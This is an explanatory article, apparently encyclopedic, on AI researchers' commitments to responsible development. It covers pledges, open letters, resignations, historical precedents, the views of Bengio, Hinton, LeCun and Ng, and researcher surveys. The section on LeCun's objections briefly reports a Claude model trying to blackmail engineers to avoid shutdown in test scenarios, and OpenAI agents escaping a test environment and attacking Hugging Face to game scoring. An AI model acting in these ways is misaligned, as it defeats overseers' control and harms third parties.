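# Responsible AI Development as a Personal Commitment: Researchers' Pledges, Open Letters and Institutional Roles

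## The forms of commitment and their precedents in science

Some AI researchers treat responsible development as a personal commitment and try to influence how companies and governments build artificial intelligence. They sign public letters, refuse certain kinds of work, resign, or take jobs in which they hope to make the systems safer. These acts have drawn wide attention since 2015, and much more since 2023. Most now concern frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

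Many of these researchers worry about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend. The prospect of superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, adds to this worry because people might be unable to correct such a system if its goals were wrong. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, could bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time for work on alignment. Other researchers object to particular uses of AI, especially weapons.

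### Four ways to commit

The most common form is the public statement, usually an open letter in which named signatories ask someone else to act. Signers address governments, companies or the public, and they hope that expert names will count as evidence with people who cannot judge the technical question themselves. An employee who signs against the employer's wishes may risk much more than a tenured professor, who risks little beyond some reputation. Signing does not by itself bind the signers, who can call for a halt and still go on training models.

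A refusal pledge binds its signers, at least morally. They promise publicly not to do or support a stated kind of work, and so give up the grants, contracts or jobs that go with it. Signers aim the pledge partly at the sponsor, who may need their skills or want their endorsement, and partly at colleagues, whom they usually invite to join. Enough refusals slow the work if the signers' skills are scarce, but if others can easily replace them, the sponsor loses only their endorsement.

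People who resign lose their salary, often company shares, and whatever influence they had from inside. They address their employer first, and also the public if they explain their reasons openly, when their inside knowledge gives their words more weight. Resigning can also hurt the cause, because the job may go to someone who worries less.

Some researchers instead take a post on a lab's safety team or at a government testing body, or found an institute. They try to change decisions by taking part in them or by doing work that the decision-makers need. This is the most direct of the four routes, and it depends almost entirely on how much authority the employer grants. The risks, which are harder to see from outside, include lower pay in government, years of work that managers ignore, and the chance of lending one's reputation to a company whose direction one cannot change.

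### What makes a commitment believable

An audience cannot see a researcher's intentions, so it has to judge them from the researcher's actions. Political scientists met the same problem in diplomacy, where a leader who means a threat and a leader who is bluffing can use identical words. A leader can show sincerity through a costly signal, an act that is credible because its cost would deter someone who did not mean it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands by making a public commitment that will lose them support among their own voters if they back down. They sink costs by spending money upfront, for example to mobilise troops, that they cannot recover whatever happens next. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this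 raises the risk of war. Fearon found the absence of bluffing puzzling, because real leaders do sometimes seem to bluff.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two mechanisms to tying hands and sunk costs: installment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can later offset. In his experiments, each mechanism could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A 2023 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI signals from governments and companies. For instance, a public commitment to test models ties the sender's hands, and money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost.

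The scheme applies fairly well to individuals. A refusal pledge ties the signer's hands, provided somebody would notice a breach and care. It also carries installment costs, because the signer turns down money again each year. Forfeited shares are a sunk cost. A scientist who spends a year retraining for safety research incurs a reducible cost, because the training is worthwhile only for somebody who stays in the field. An ordinary signature on an open letter fits none of these categories, because the signer has made no promise that could be broken.

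Suppose, for example, that a company has 100 employees, 30 of whom believe it is endangering the public. If employees can sign a protest letter without risking anything, all 30 sign, and perhaps 35 others do too, out of friendship or because their whole team has signed. The chance that any one signer holds the belief is then 46%, compared with 30% for an employee picked at random. Now suppose that the only way to protest is to leave and forfeit shares worth two years' pay. Perhaps six of the 30 leave, along with one other person who had a better offer anyway. The chance that any one leaver holds the belief is then about 86%. Leaving is much stronger evidence of what each person believes, but the public sees seven people protest instead of 65, and 24 employees who believe the company is endangering the public stay quiet.

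A commitment with a high financial price deters some sincere people as well as insincere ones. The price also has to be high for the person paying it, and giving up shares means less to someone who is already rich. Paying it is evidence only of sincerity, because people can give up a fortune over a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

### Why one lab's promise is not enough

Even if researchers convince the managers of one lab, they face a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. In the simplest version, two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. Higher numbers are better for the lab concerned.

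| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival slows down, it gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

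Suppose Lab A now promises to slow down, and everybody believes it because its managers have made the promise impossible to break. Lab B still gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down, so it races. Lab A then gets 0, which is worse than if it had promised nothing. The promise's credibility does not help, because Lab B did not race out of doubt about Lab A.

A conditional promise works better. If Lab A can bind itself to slow down exactly when Lab B does, Lab B must choose between 3 (both slow down) and 1 (both race), so it slows down. This requires that Lab A can see what Lab B is doing, and that Lab B trusts Lab A not to race to get 4 once Lab B has slowed. A government could also change the payoffs. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 1 point for racing makes slowing down the better choice for both labs. Repeated rounds can help too. If each lab threatens to race forever after a breach,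 cooperation holds as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. The threat doesn't work if the first lab to pull ahead wins permanently.

The weakest part of the argument is probably the payoff of 4 for racing alone. Someone who thinks a lab racing alone could lose control of its own system might make it 2. Each lab would then prefer to slow down if the other did, and a single credible promise from Lab A would be enough, since Lab B would get 3 for slowing down and 2 for racing. Researchers who publish warnings about AI are often, in effect, trying to persuade labs and governments that the real payoffs are closer to these.

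Individual scientists face a smaller version of the same problem. A scientist who turns down a job loses the salary, and the employer may hire someone else. Scientists in other fields faced this long before AI.

### Wiener's refusal, 1947

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1947) refused a request from a researcher at an aircraft corporation who was working on controlled missiles and wanted a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the US government during the war. He published his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels*. Wiener had himself developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, as Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts.

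Norbert Wiener wrote that scholars customarily gave information to any serious enquirer, but that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody could assume that doing so was necessarily innocent. He argued that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He granted that he was censoring his own ideas and that this might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

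Wiener knew that his refusal would do almost nothing to keep the paper from missile builders. He told his correspondent to request it from the government organisation that owned it, and he called his own protest "pro forma". He valued the chance to raise the moral issue and let other scientists decide for themselves before they received similar requests. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and conceded that the logic of Wiener's critics was more consistent. The United States later built large numbers of guided missiles.

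### The recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–75

Biologists had more success a generation later, over experiments that joined genes from different species. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that such hybrids might escape and spread. In July 1974 a committee of eleven, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg and including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The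 committee admitted that the risk was potential, not demonstrated, and that the halt would postpone or even end some worthwhile research.

The letter was both an open letter and a refusal pledge, and some of the signers were stopping their own line of work. Many scientists protested. Everyone still observed the moratorium, according to both the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg was not a neutral witness, and the library's history may rely on his account.

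In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where AI researchers would draw up their own principles in 2017. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported the scientists' agreement that most of the work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The middle biological level required a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed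 various laws, but none passed.

Nearly thirty years later, Berg counted hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. He credited the public's trust to the scientists having raised the alarm themselves, against their own interests. They also had a less selfless motive. *Trust in Science*, a later paper on gene editing, quotes Berg as saying that researchers feared a public debate would bring crippling restrictions on their field.

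The biologists cooperated despite the incentives in the payoff table, partly because the NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The first halt was also short and narrow, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Berg doubted that the model would work in disputes where economic self-interest or deep moral conflict plays a large part.

### The pledge against "Star Wars", 1985–86

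In 1983 President Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", sought researchers at universities. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began to circulate a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" (reprinted in Thomsen, 2018, *The Strategic Defense Initiative*). Signers argued that a reliable shield was not technically feasible, that a partial one would feed the arms race, and that anyone who took the money would help to legitimise the programme in Congress. As the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out, a physicist could have declined the grants privately, so the public pledge was meant for Congress and the voters. AI researchers revived this form of public refusal in 2018 with a pledge against autonomous weapons.

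According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the SDI pledge by May 1986. They included majorities in 59 physics departments and 57% of the faculty in the top 20 departments. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut, one of the organisers, later counted nearly 7,000 signers, including 21 Nobel laureates. Staff at industrial and government laboratories wrote a letter to Congress instead, because they had little control over their funding sources and, for some, a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign.

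The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel in June 1985, giving up a fee of $1,000 a day, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, explaining why nobody could trust the software that the missile shield would need. These essays became the basis of his *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, and they let readers check his reasons instead of relying on his sacrifice.

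The pledge did not leave the programme short of researchers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, the SDI office said it had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them, and its chief scientist claimed that most signers worked in irrelevant disciplines. He had an interest in playing down the protest, but an organiser of the pledge also conceded that many people were still willing to do the work. Even at Cornell, an electrical engineer used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals, Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*. Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the concern about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution in restraining university research.

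The effect on Congress is harder to judge. Kogut claimed that the campaign had convinced many members. Physics Today's *SDI* reported in January 1987 that Congress had approved $3.5 billion of the $5.35 billion Reagan requested for fiscal 1987. Forty-nine senators had complained that the programme was rushing towards a premature decision. But the approved sum was still more than double that of fiscal 1985, and the magazine gave technical, strategic, fiscal and political reasons for the programme's loss of momentum. The scientists' doubts surely contributed to the technical reasons, but nobody seems to have measured how much the pledge added to ordinary expert testimony.

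The Defense Secretary declared the "Star Wars" era over in May 1993. By then the programme had spent almost $35 billion without fielding a single system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Era Ends as Aspin Changes Focus*. In *SMDC History*, an official US Army account, Lang (2018) attributes the era's end to the collapse of the Soviet Union.

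## Why leading researchers changed direction, and why others did not

Some of the best-known AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, now fear that their whole science is heading for disaster. Earlier scientists had narrower concerns. Paul Berg's committee halted two types of experiment, and the physicists who refused SDI money objected to a single military programme. Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun in 2019. All three had helped to develop deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's AI. LeCun watched the same progress but was not alarmed.

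### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio described such a change in unusual detail in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He began research in 1986 and for most of his career wanted to find out how intelligence works. He suspected that a few simple principles might explain it, as they do in physics. He gave little thought to misuse because his systems were so far from human abilities, and he now calls this short-sighted.

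As companies adopted deep learning, Bengio thought more about its effects on society, mainly the good ones. He worked on applications in medicine and climate, and his talks with social scientists led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a statement of ethical principles, in 2017–18. He therefore felt responsible for how people used AI well before he worried that humanity might lose control of it. He was then thinking of harms such as discrimination and autonomous weapons, which laws could address.

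Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warned about losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but did not change course. He thought that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, that society would enjoy large benefits long before then, and that it was hard to design safety mechanisms for systems nobody had invented yet. He was glad that other people were studying the problem, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

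When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, although OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had argued in his papers that reasoning needed ingredients these models lacked, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply them. If more computing power was already closing part of the gap, and his method might close the rest, human-level AI could hardly be centuries away. He revised his estimate of when it would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

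The shorter timeline made other problems urgent. Someone with little skill or money could adapt a harmless chatbot for malicious ends, or turn it into an agent that acts on the internet. Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to control such an agent. He signed the pause letter that spring.

He said the change was painful. He had built his identity around doing something useful, and he now had to ask whether his work was contributing to a catastrophe. He thought most people would push such a question aside or look for reassuring arguments, and some days he wished he could do the same. But he kept thinking of his grandchild, who was 20 months old.

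This is Bengio's own memory of his reasoning, though it doesn't especially flatter him. It suggests that he had understood most of the argument by 2019 and that ChatGPT mainly changed his expected timeline. He also didn't claim to know that disaster was coming. He recalled that in 1939 Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction perhaps a 10% chance of working and thought it cautious to play this down, while Leo Szilard thought it cautious to assume it would work and take precautions. Bengio wants scientists to make claims as carefully as Fermi did, and decision-makers to prepare as Szilard did.

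By January 2026 Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of research at LawZero, the non-profit he had founded, he told Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. He now believed that developers could build AI without hidden goals by training it to make honest predictions about the world and giving it no aims of its own. He admitted that few people who worry about catastrophic risk shared this confidence. He was also no less worried about what companies were doing. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were on the horizon and that deploying them was unacceptable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

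### Hinton's and Russell's reasons

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He had come to suspect that digital systems learn in a better way than brains do. Bengio drew on a talk Hinton gave about this in Cambridge the same month. Computers calculate exactly, so many copies of one network can each learn from different data and then pool the results by exchanging their connection strengths. No two brains have the same wiring, so people have to put what they know into words, and speech carries only about 39 bits per second.

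A network with 100 billion connections, each stored as a 16-bit number, would take about 1,300 years to read aloud at 39 bits per second, while a 400-gigabit-per-second link between two computers could carry it in four seconds. Hinton concluded that an AI built on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass it. This seems sound for how much a system can learn, but less secure for judgement. The argument also doesn't address what the system would try to do, so somebody could accept all of it and still expect superhuman AI to be safe.

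In 2024 Hinton put the risk at over 50% on his own judgement, but at 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of colleagues who worried less. According to International Business Times Australia, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knew how to estimate it.

Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, was convinced before ChatGPT was released. He had published his main argument by 2014, and it doesn't depend on any particular technique. A machine pursues the objective people give it, and people tend to leave things out. If a hospital's AI has to cut waiting times and its objective doesn't include patients' health, it may turn the sickest away. A more capable machine finds more such shortcuts. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach its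 objective once it is off.

In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers about Russell's argument for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. The typical respondent thus held roughly the view Bengio had held after reading Russell's book.

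### LeCun's and Ng's objections

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, does not think today's systems pose a catastrophic risk, as Goldman noted. In 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Bengio had said about 20% the year before. Their figures differ by a factor of at least 2,000, though the two men may not have had the same catastrophe in mind.

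LeCun has long argued that large language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. They learn to predict text, and he thinks they neither understand the physical world nor plan reliably. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that would build systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. If he is right, Bengio mistook fluent language for something deeper. LeCun also denies that intelligent machines would want power. He argues that humans compete for dominance because they evolved to, and that engineers can choose other objectives for machines. He expects AI to become safe through gradual engineering, as aircraft did.

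His claim about language models offers reassurance mostly about timing, since he too wants to build machines as intelligent as people. His point about dominance is a good reply to anyone who imagines AI with human ambitions. It works less well against Russell's argument, in which a machine resists interference only because interference would stop it from reaching its objective. Some tests fit Russell's account. Goldman mentions that one of Anthropic's Claude models, in certain scenarios, tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to prevent a shutdown.

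Those scenarios were artificial, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. They did so mainly to learn how the test was scored and game it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The attack casts some doubt on the view that engineers can simply choose a machine's objectives, though it doesn't show that such agents could threaten humanity. The comparison with aircraft holds only if AI accidents stay small enough for people to learn from them.

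Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, and has taught machine learning to millions of people online. In 2015 he likened worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a remark that NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* recalled in 2026. The comparison implies that the problem could arise one day but is too distant to worry about now. Few colleagues would have disagreed in 2015. A year later, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061, and Bengio also thought the problem was distant until the winter of 2022–23.

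Ng has not followed Bengio since. He argues that strict rules would hurt open-source developers and protect large companies, and he suspects some of those companies of encouraging fear for that reason. In early 2025 he urged people to speak of "responsible AI" rather than "AI safety", because in his view harm depends on how people apply a technology. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The analogy fits an agent less well than a chatbot that drafts letters, because an agent picks its own intermediate steps and may cause harm that the person who deployed it never chose.

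Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, cited Ng's Mars remark to NDTV as a warning against trusting famous names. That is fair, but it applies equally to Hinton. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, have been much less worried than he is. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which 88 of them gave AI a median 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts said 3%. However, both groups answered before GPT-4 existed, and skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to an unprecedented technology.

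### What could explain the split

New evidence best explains when Bengio and Hinton changed direction. Both did so within months of ChatGPT's release, and the views of other researchers shifted too. Grace and colleagues found that between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the year by which AI researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome from such machines fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. On average, they expected human-level AI sooner but did not consider it more dangerous. LeCun and Ng are less unusual in this respect than their public quarrels with Hinton suggest.

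Seniority and money probably have more effect on who speaks out than on who worries. Bengio and Russell were tenured professors and Hinton had reached retirement age, so speaking out posed little risk to their careers. But LeCun and Ng were also free to say what they liked, and in Grace and colleagues' survey, senior and junior respondents gave similar probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. Junior employees risk more by speaking out, so the public hears disproportionately from eminent researchers.

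Contacts may have helped bring the arguments to Bengio's attention. He read Russell's book because he was evaluating it before publication, and his essay thanks several people who work on AI safety, including David Krueger. But he knew the arguments for years before they moved him, and LeCun belonged to the same circle of deep-learning pioneers. A researcher's workplace may matter more. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the lab researchers. Lab staff may know more about the newest systems, or they may have persuaded one another to expect explosive growth.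 Interviews with 25 people cannot settle this, and Krueger is a prominent advocate of action on AI risk.

Self-interest can push in either direction. Bengio told Goldman about "motivated cognition", in which people avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, and said he had experienced this with his own research. It could explain why somebody who builds AI for a living finds reasons to stay calm. LeCun's new company also gains if investors believe that language models are a dead end. But warnings bring attention and grants, and a lab that warns about its own product may make it look more powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who discussed the risks in filmed interviews, invited viewers to be suspicious because a lab pays her, SMARTmania reported. Bengio is most optimistic about the method his own organisation is developing. Almost anybody's position can be explained by self-interest,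 so such explanations are weak evidence about who is right.

### How typical the prominent voices are

AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. It published its most recent round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the main figures. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked researchers about their values and concerns. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports the team's first findings, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the worries in more detail.

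| | AI Impacts, 2023 round | AI Impacts, 2024 round | UCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fieldwork** | October 2023 | December 2024 | June–July 2024 |
| **People invited** | about 18,500 | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| **Response rate** | about 15% | 10% | 7.6% |
| **Responses analysed** | 2,778 | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| **Main result on extreme risk** | median 5%, mean 16.2% | median 10%, mean 18.3% | 3% named it as their greatest worry |

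The AI Impacts percentages are the researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median doubled, but the answers changed little. Across the three versions of the question combined, about 47% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this shift of about four percentage points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

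Hinton's 10% is therefore fairly ordinary among AI researchers, although his estimate covered a single decade and the survey set no time limit. LeCun's figure is unusual. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave at least 25%, which is higher than Bengio's 2023 estimate.

Small changes in wording can change these figures substantially. In 2023, respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean of 9% when they divided 100% among five possible results of human-level AI, but gave extinction or disempowerment 16.2% when asked about it directly. The first figure should, if anything, have been higher, because respondents were told to assume that human-level AI would exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to an even larger effect on forecasts of dates. Respondents to the 2023 survey put the even-chance date for automating all tasks at 2047, but for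 automating all occupations at 2116.

The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of AI Impacts' questions start from the perspective of people who expect doom. The UCL team made a similar criticism. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replied that it had asked about extinction or something similar in four different ways and got similar answers. This is fair evidence that the result didn't come from one odd question, but all four questions could share the same slant.

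UCL asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 11% of the answers concerned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs, against 3% for existential risk. Counting answers about alignment or control (4%) and disempowerment (1%) as existential risk raises the total to only about 8%. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry most about harm that AI is already doing. But Bengio and Hinton are clearly unusual in putting the extreme risk first. Tech Brew (2025) reported from the same UCL survey that 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and only 9% saw more risks. Many researchers agree with LeCun and Ng on another point too. In 2023, 55% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed thought that people's concerns about future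 AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not answer. The UCL response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and only 5.3% finished it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but this check cannot show whether worried people within each group were more likely to reply than calm ones. Strong self-selection can greatly change the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the mean answer was 50.5% before the event started.

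The surveys also provide little evidence about frontier labs. About 77% of UCL's respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and AI Impacts thinks that lab researchers are probably under-represented in its sample because their employers publish less than they used to. Many of the people who have signed employee letters or resigned in protest therefore belong to a group that nobody has surveyed well.

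Researchers who agree about the risk can still disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. Respondents agreed far more about safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritise more. These answers predate the incidents of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that nearly 40% of 103 researchers polled online in October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but the poll is too small to show whether opinion has changed.

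Bengio seems closer to the majority on personal responsibility. Two thirds of UCL's respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their systems' real-world effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who knew that technologists had often passed that responsibility on to users.

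## Open letters from the research community

Researchers who feel responsible for how AI turns out can act on it without changing jobs by signing an open letter, and thousands have. Bengio and Russell have signed nearly every prominent letter since 2015. Signers have usually addressed companies and governments that had no duty to reply, and their requests have ranged from more research funding to a worldwide prohibition.

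### From draft to release

The organisers of an open letter do most of their work before they publish it. The pause letter of March 2023 is the best documented case. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, wrote it after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signers learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign, so they could accept or decline the wording but not change it. Struckman and Kupiec report in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that FLI personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publication.

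Organisers recruit the first signers in private because journalists care about who signs a letter at least as much as what it demands. Experts are also probably more willing to sign when other experts already have. When the pause letter came out, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers and opened its story with two of them, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute then let anyone add their name on its website.

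This openness soon embarrassed the Future of Life Institute (FLI), when somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended and pranksters added false names. An early copy of the list falsely included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun. FLI said it had then improved its process and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine. FLI says it now confirms each signer's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the entry. It says it marks a signature as verified only after direct contact with the signer or a public declaration by them.

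These checks answer the objection about false signatures fairly well for the famous signers but less well for the thousands listed below them. The totals are also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures on the pause letter within two months, but FLI now shows 31,810, perhaps because it removed entries it couldn't confirm. The organisers of the October 2026 letter printed each signer's title, institution and country, which helps colleagues spot false entries.

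### A request for research, 2015

FLI published its first major letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, and addressed it mainly to other researchers and their funders. Signers recommended more research on making AI safe and useful, which they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask anyone to stop anything. They attached a long list of open problems in computer science, law and economics. Thousands of people signed, including LeCun, Bengio and Hinton.

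Musk, who had attended the conference, gave FLI $10 million a few days after the letter came out. About 300 teams applied for funding, and in July FLI awarded roughly $7 million to 37 of them, an average of about $190,000 each. Musk might well have given the money without the letter, since he already knew the organisers. The signatures probably mattered more to the applicants, who could now tell their departments that the leaders of the field considered the subject respectable.

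This is the clearest case of signers getting what they asked for, because one rich donor could meet the request alone. No lab had to slow down, so the collective action problem never arose.

FLI held another conference in January 2017, at Asilomar, where attendees adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of attendees. The Asilomar AI Principles had no means of enforcement, and six years later the pause letter quoted one of them and said nobody was following it.

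### The pause letter, 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs did not arrange this quickly, the signers said, governments should impose a moratorium.

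The signers asked labs and independent experts to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. A system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They did not ask anybody to withdraw GPT-4 or to halt AI research in general.

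FLI believed that companies might like a pause but felt unable to stop alone because of the race between labs, so it asked for a joint one. It suggested defining the limit by the amount of computation in a training run, which an inspector could in principle measure. In the payoff table for two labs, FLI was trying to move both from 1 point each to 3. But a letter cannot make one lab's promise conditional on another's or punish a lab that ignores the pause. FLI therefore had to rely on persuasion. It quoted OpenAI's own statement that the leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power, and said that point had come.

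No lab paused in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He did not present this as a concession to the letter, complaining that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The letter's signers had made no promises, and Musk, who was one of them, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after its release.

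Other well-known people disagreed with the request itself. Bill Gates did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for over twenty years, refused to sign because he wanted an indefinite halt. Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not sign either.

When the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected statements from prominent signers in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The psychologist Gary Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and noted that no new laws had passed. FLI itself instead pointed to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls in which Americans favoured a slowdown, though ChatGPT's success would probably have led to some of these anyway. Two years later, The Decoder's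 *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had not affected the industry's pace at all.

### What the signers wanted

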